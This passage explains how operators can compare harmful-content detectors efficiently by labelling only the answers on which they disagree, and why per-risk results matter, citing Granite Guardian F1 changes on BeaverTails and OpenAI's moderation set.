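Once two detectors' thresholds are fixed, an operator can compare them with fewer labels by labelling only answers on which they disagree. An answer that both flag, or both pass, affects their results equally, so it doesn't change which one is better. If they disagree on 6 percent of answers, a random sample of 5,000 contains about 300 disagreements. Labelling 500 randomly chosen disagreements instead would take a tenth of the work and give a more precise comparison. It would not reveal how many errors both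 detectors miss, so the operator still needs some labels from ordinary traffic.

Operators need results for each risk because an average can hide opposite changes, even within one risk. Granite Guardian's average F1 on harmful content barely changed from version 3.3 to 4.1. But in the IBM Research results without written reasoning, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.79 on BeaverTails and rose from 0.77 to 0.83 on OpenAI's moderation set. An operator should therefore keep the labelled sample, repeat the test before each detector upgrade, and add new answers to the sample whenever the model that writes them changes.
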